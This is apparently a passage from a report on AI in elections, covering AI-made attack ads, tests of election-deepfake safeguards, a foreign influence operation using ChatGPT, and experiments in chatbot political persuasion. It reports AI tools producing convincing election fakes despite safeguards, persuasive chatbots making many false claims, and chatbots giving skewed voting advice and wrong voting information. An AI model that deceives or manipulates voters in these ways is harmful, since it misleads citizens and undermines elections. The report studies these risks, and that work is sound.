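These figures depend partly on how hard people looked. The Wesleyan Media Project finds the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff's monitoring, then uses estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm, of what each ad cost to run. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, explains in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that it catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses, so the real total is higher. The same problem affects the 2024 figure, and the growth since then may be less extreme than it appears. On the other hand, the method counts the full cost of running an ad even if AI supplied only a single shot of a handshake.

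AI-made ads also accounted for less than 3% of the campaign's ad spending, on either of two estimates of the total. *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) put the total above $7 billion by late October, while *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cited an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion.

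The most discussed ad came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It shows a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing in a Bible with crayons. The words are mostly Talarico's own, but the ad changes some of them and removes context, according to Walker (2026) in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*. A notice that AI generated some of the video appears only after 20 seconds, when a viewer has already heard most of the message. PolitiFact found six other AI-made ads mocking Talarico, all from a group called Citizens for Sanity, and noted that candidates of both parties had used AI in the Texas primaries.

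Talarico used the ads to argue against Paxton. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one reply in which Talarico walks past television sets showing the attacks, and another with the line "Made by humans, not AI." It is therefore uncertain whether the ad helped or hurt Paxton. In the EU, point 8(b) would probably not have covered the video generator, but Paxton's campaign would have had to disclose that the video was a deepfake.

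Of the 164 American political ads using AI that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by September, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. Four states prohibit some deepfakes in them and 27 more require some form of disclosure, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Georgia does not require disclosure, and a Republican-aligned group ran unlabelled deepfakes there of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. In Michigan, by contrast, one ad disclosed its use of AI both in writing and aloud. It put Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, into an invented board game with a "Death to America" card.

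Many of these ads are closer to animated insults than to fake evidence. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content with AI, found that influencers and consultants mostly make the use of AI obvious or use it for promotion, to limit legal and reputational risk. An obvious fake can still hurt its target, because viewers may keep the bad impression even when they know the scene is invented.

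Neither the spending figures nor the election results can show whether any of this affected votes. Campaigns spend most in the races they expect to be close, and they ran AI-made ads alongside many more ordinary ones.

### Safeguards and foreign operations

Companies that sell AI tools can refuse to make deceptive election content, but they do so unevenly. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the tests, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six chatbots in one part of the study consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections, though they made some factual errors. But in the tests of images, audio and video, every tool produced convincing false content, and most chatbots could not recognise such content as AI-made,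 even when they had generated it themselves. By October two of the tools had become more permissive, while ChatGPT had started to return cartoons instead of realistic pictures.

The tests show what someone could make with these tools, not how often anyone did or whether voters believed it. But they suggest that technical barriers had little to do with the low counts of 2024. Point 8(b) would be an awkward remedy because it covers systems intended to influence elections, and these tools are mostly general-purpose.

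Foreign operations have the same tools. Ahmed notes that in October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 of these stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. This counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but no easier to distribute, because the quality of the writing helped persuade editors that the stories were real journalism. Still, the published stories may have had few readers, and there is no evidence that they affected a vote. Point 8(b) would probably not have applied to ChatGPT in this case.

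Foreign operations that did not need AI are also easy to attribute to it. A 2024 video that falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run used a hired actor, and *WIRED*'s database wrongly listed a video with a stage actor as AI-generated, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute analysis.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Walker that this is a bigger worry than people being fooled by fakes.

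In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph taken at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real, and reporters and others at the event had filmed it. Doubt can also arise without a politician encouraging it. Verdict describes a clip of the British MP Rachael Maskell that spread in 2024 and looked AI-made because the sound did not match her lips. The footage was genuine, but it was from 2015 and people were passing it off as recent.

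The best evidence on whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation comes from five survey experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real politician's scandal or watched a video of it, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was written, but generally not when it was a video. But the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-made video. By March 2026, 85% of Americans in a Marist poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, expected AI-generated content to spread misinformation about the midterms. People who expect fakes may be more likely to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.

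## Can AI systems change how people vote?

In experiments, chatbots can change people's political opinions, and some participants say afterwards that they would vote differently. It is much less certain how many votes this would change in a real election, where voters have to choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers first ask people for their views, for example by having them rate a candidate from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, and others to a control group that has no such conversation. Everyone then answers the same question again. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so any difference between their final ratings is probably due to the chatbot. Some studies instead compare people whose chatbots argued for opposite sides. A follow-up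 survey weeks later shows how much of the effect has lasted.

Nobody had a comparison like this for Romania's TikTok videos or the American attack ads.

People can rate a candidate higher after talking to a chatbot and still vote the same way. A four-point rise in a candidate's average rating therefore does not mean that 4% of people have switched sides. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 10 to 20 will almost certainly still vote for the rival, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 might switch. Asking people how they intend to vote is a more direct measure, but they may not vote the way they tell a survey they will.

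### Experiments with 77,000 people in the UK

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade the participant of a set position on one of 707 political issues, in areas such as healthcare and immigration. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven turns, or nine minutes.

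The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with the control group, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them by about 9. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, which was roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

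Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the big developers' safeguards. That is plausible, but their own set-up used a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, to pick the replies. A group without access to such a model would have to find a substitute.

The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

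Many of the claims the AI models made were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run short of accurate ones. The researchers estimated that a system combining every technique they tested would move opinions by 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

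Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the figures may understate what current systems can do. But the study measured opinions on issues, which many people hold less firmly than their choice of party.

### Experiments before three national elections

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbot was instructed to be respectful and rely on facts. The models in the experiments included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots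 can influence voters* (2025).

A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. About a third of the effect in the US remained a month later.

The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 people in Canada in the week before the April 2025 election, and with more than 2,100 in Poland in the two weeks before the presidential election that May. The effects were about three times as large as in the US. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, note that an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of more than ten points. Effects were probably smaller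 in the US presidential race because Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump and Harris, while few voters had a settled view on psychedelics. If so, chatbots could matter more in referendums on unfamiliar questions than in contests between famous politicians.

About one in 25 participants in the US and one in ten in Canada and Poland also changed their voting intention, according to David Rand, a senior author of both studies, in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These are the most relevant figures for elections, but they probably overstate how many votes were won or lost, because participants were surveyed soon after the conversation and some of the change may have faded before they voted.

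Most of the chatbots' persuasive effect again came from citing facts. When the researchers prevented them from doing so, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, even though both had the same instructions. Czarnek suggested that the models reproduce an imbalance in what people write and share.

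### Do personalised messages work better?

The experiments offer little support for the idea that AI can find the right argument for each voter. That idea is behind much of the worry about ad targeting, one of the European Commission's main examples of a high-risk election system. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, including their initial opinion, age, gender and party. This added an average of 0.43 points to the effect, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

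*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial issues in the US, which found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages had no clear advantage either, which conflicts with the British result. The British experiments were very large, so their finding on conversation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the disagreement suggests that the advantage depends on how the conversation works.

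Researchers disagreed about personalised persuasion long before chatbots. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says most scholars believe it works, while others doubt that different groups respond very differently to the same message. If people mostly respond alike, a tailored argument has little advantage over a good general one.

These null and near-null results only concern tailoring what a message says. An ad-targeting system also decides who gets the message, and a campaign that can identify undecided voters saves money even if it sends them all the same ad. The "generic" chatbots in the British experiments were also already partly personalised, because a chatbot without a personal profile can still adapt to what someone tells it during the conversation.

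### From a survey to a ballot box

The strongest reason for doubt is that most voters have other things to do and may not give an AI system the attention that participants did. The participants had signed up for a study, and in the British experiments they received a fee. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, since the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have. Participants did stay for seven turns when two would have earned them the fee, but it is easier to keep someone talking than to get them to start.

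Political advertising in real campaigns also has a small effect on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point. The chatbots had larger effects. Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because a conversation takes much more of a voter's time than a 30-second ad.

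Voters may also discount what a chatbot tells them if it seems partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot that carries a party's name might therefore be less persuasive than one that looks neutral. Still, the AI in the *Nature* study swayed participants even though they knew it would try to persuade them.

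Finally, rival parties can use the same tools. If two equally persuasive chatbots reach similar numbers of voters, their effects on the result will roughly cancel out. But one party's chatbot may be more persuasive, since the British results show that training makes a large difference and a rich party can pay for more of it. Even if the effects did cancel out, both chatbots would have told voters many false things.

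### A hypothetical election

A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose that 1,000,000 people vote in a two-party election and 5% of them, or 50,000, talk to a chatbot that favours party A. If 2% of those 50,000 switch from party B to party A, B loses 1,000 votes and A gains 1,000, so the margin between the parties moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

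The change in the margin is therefore twice the reach times the share who switch. The table shows the result for other values, including 4%, which matches the American figure for changed voting intentions.

| Share of voters reached | 0.5% of them switch | 2% switch | 4% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points (100 votes) | 0.04 points (400 votes) | 0.08 points (800 votes) |
| 5% | 0.05 points (500 votes) | 0.2 points (2,000 votes) | 0.4 points (4,000 votes) |
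| 20% | 0.2 points (2,000 votes) | 0.8 points (8,000 votes) | 1.6 points (16,000 votes) |

The switching rate in the table is a net figure. If party B also has a chatbot that wins back three voters for every four that A gains, the original 2% falls to 0.5%. If the conversations take place a month before the vote and only a third of the switchers keep their new choice, the 2,000 votes fall to about 670. A voter who stays at home rather than changing sides moves the margin by one vote instead of two.

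In most elections, effects of this size would not change the winner. The top two parties in Slovakia in 2023 finished about five points apart. If the chatbot had reached 5% of voters, half of them would have had to switch from the first-place party to the second to close that gap. But a shift of 0.2 points could decide a very close race, and a chatbot that reached 20% of voters could matter in a moderately close one.

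### Chatbots that nobody built for elections

General-purpose chatbots already have an audience, whereas a campaign would have to find one for its own chatbot. Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum to an AI system before a local school board election and asking which candidate was the closest match.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Other surveys give different figures because they ask different questions. In May, 15% of registered voters told the polling firm Change Research that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles, according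 to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, a broader category that may include questions about dates.

So perhaps one American adult in ten uses AI to help decide how to vote, twice the share in the hypothetical example. The effect on an election depends on whether the chatbots' answers favor the same side.

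Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority compared four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) with two established voter advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. It gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked them for voting advice (Euronews, 2025). In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing list GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025).

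Every party had the same number of profiles, so the two parties should have come first far less often. AlgoSoc notes that several other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The authority did not need to find intent to mislead. The two parties may have come first so often simply because people write about them most as representatives of the right and the left.

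The test shows that the chatbots gave poor advice, but not that anyone followed it. Both parties they favoured went on to lose seats, though those parties might have lost more without the help. In an answer to parliament published on its official publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government acknowledged that national law gave it too little basis to regulate the use of such chatbots as voting aids.

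Chatbots can also affect an election by giving people wrong information about voting, such as the wrong date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and run before the US midterms. The testers asked questions that people commonly type into Google. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. According to NPR, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable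 results on the web.

Other testers found similar problems. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) warns that hostile groups can also manipulate chatbots' answers by targeting topics on which there is little authoritative information. OpenAI had added official voting information to ChatGPT by 20 October, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), but the *Post* found that partnerships to provide such information did not prevent significant errors.

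The number of people at risk is probably small. If 12% of adults each asked AI one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about seven adults in 1,000 would get a misleading answer. Many of them would learn the right date or deadline elsewhere. The mistakes would change the margin only if they affected one side's supporters more than the other's. That is possible, because the tools work better for some people than for others. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish-language voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.
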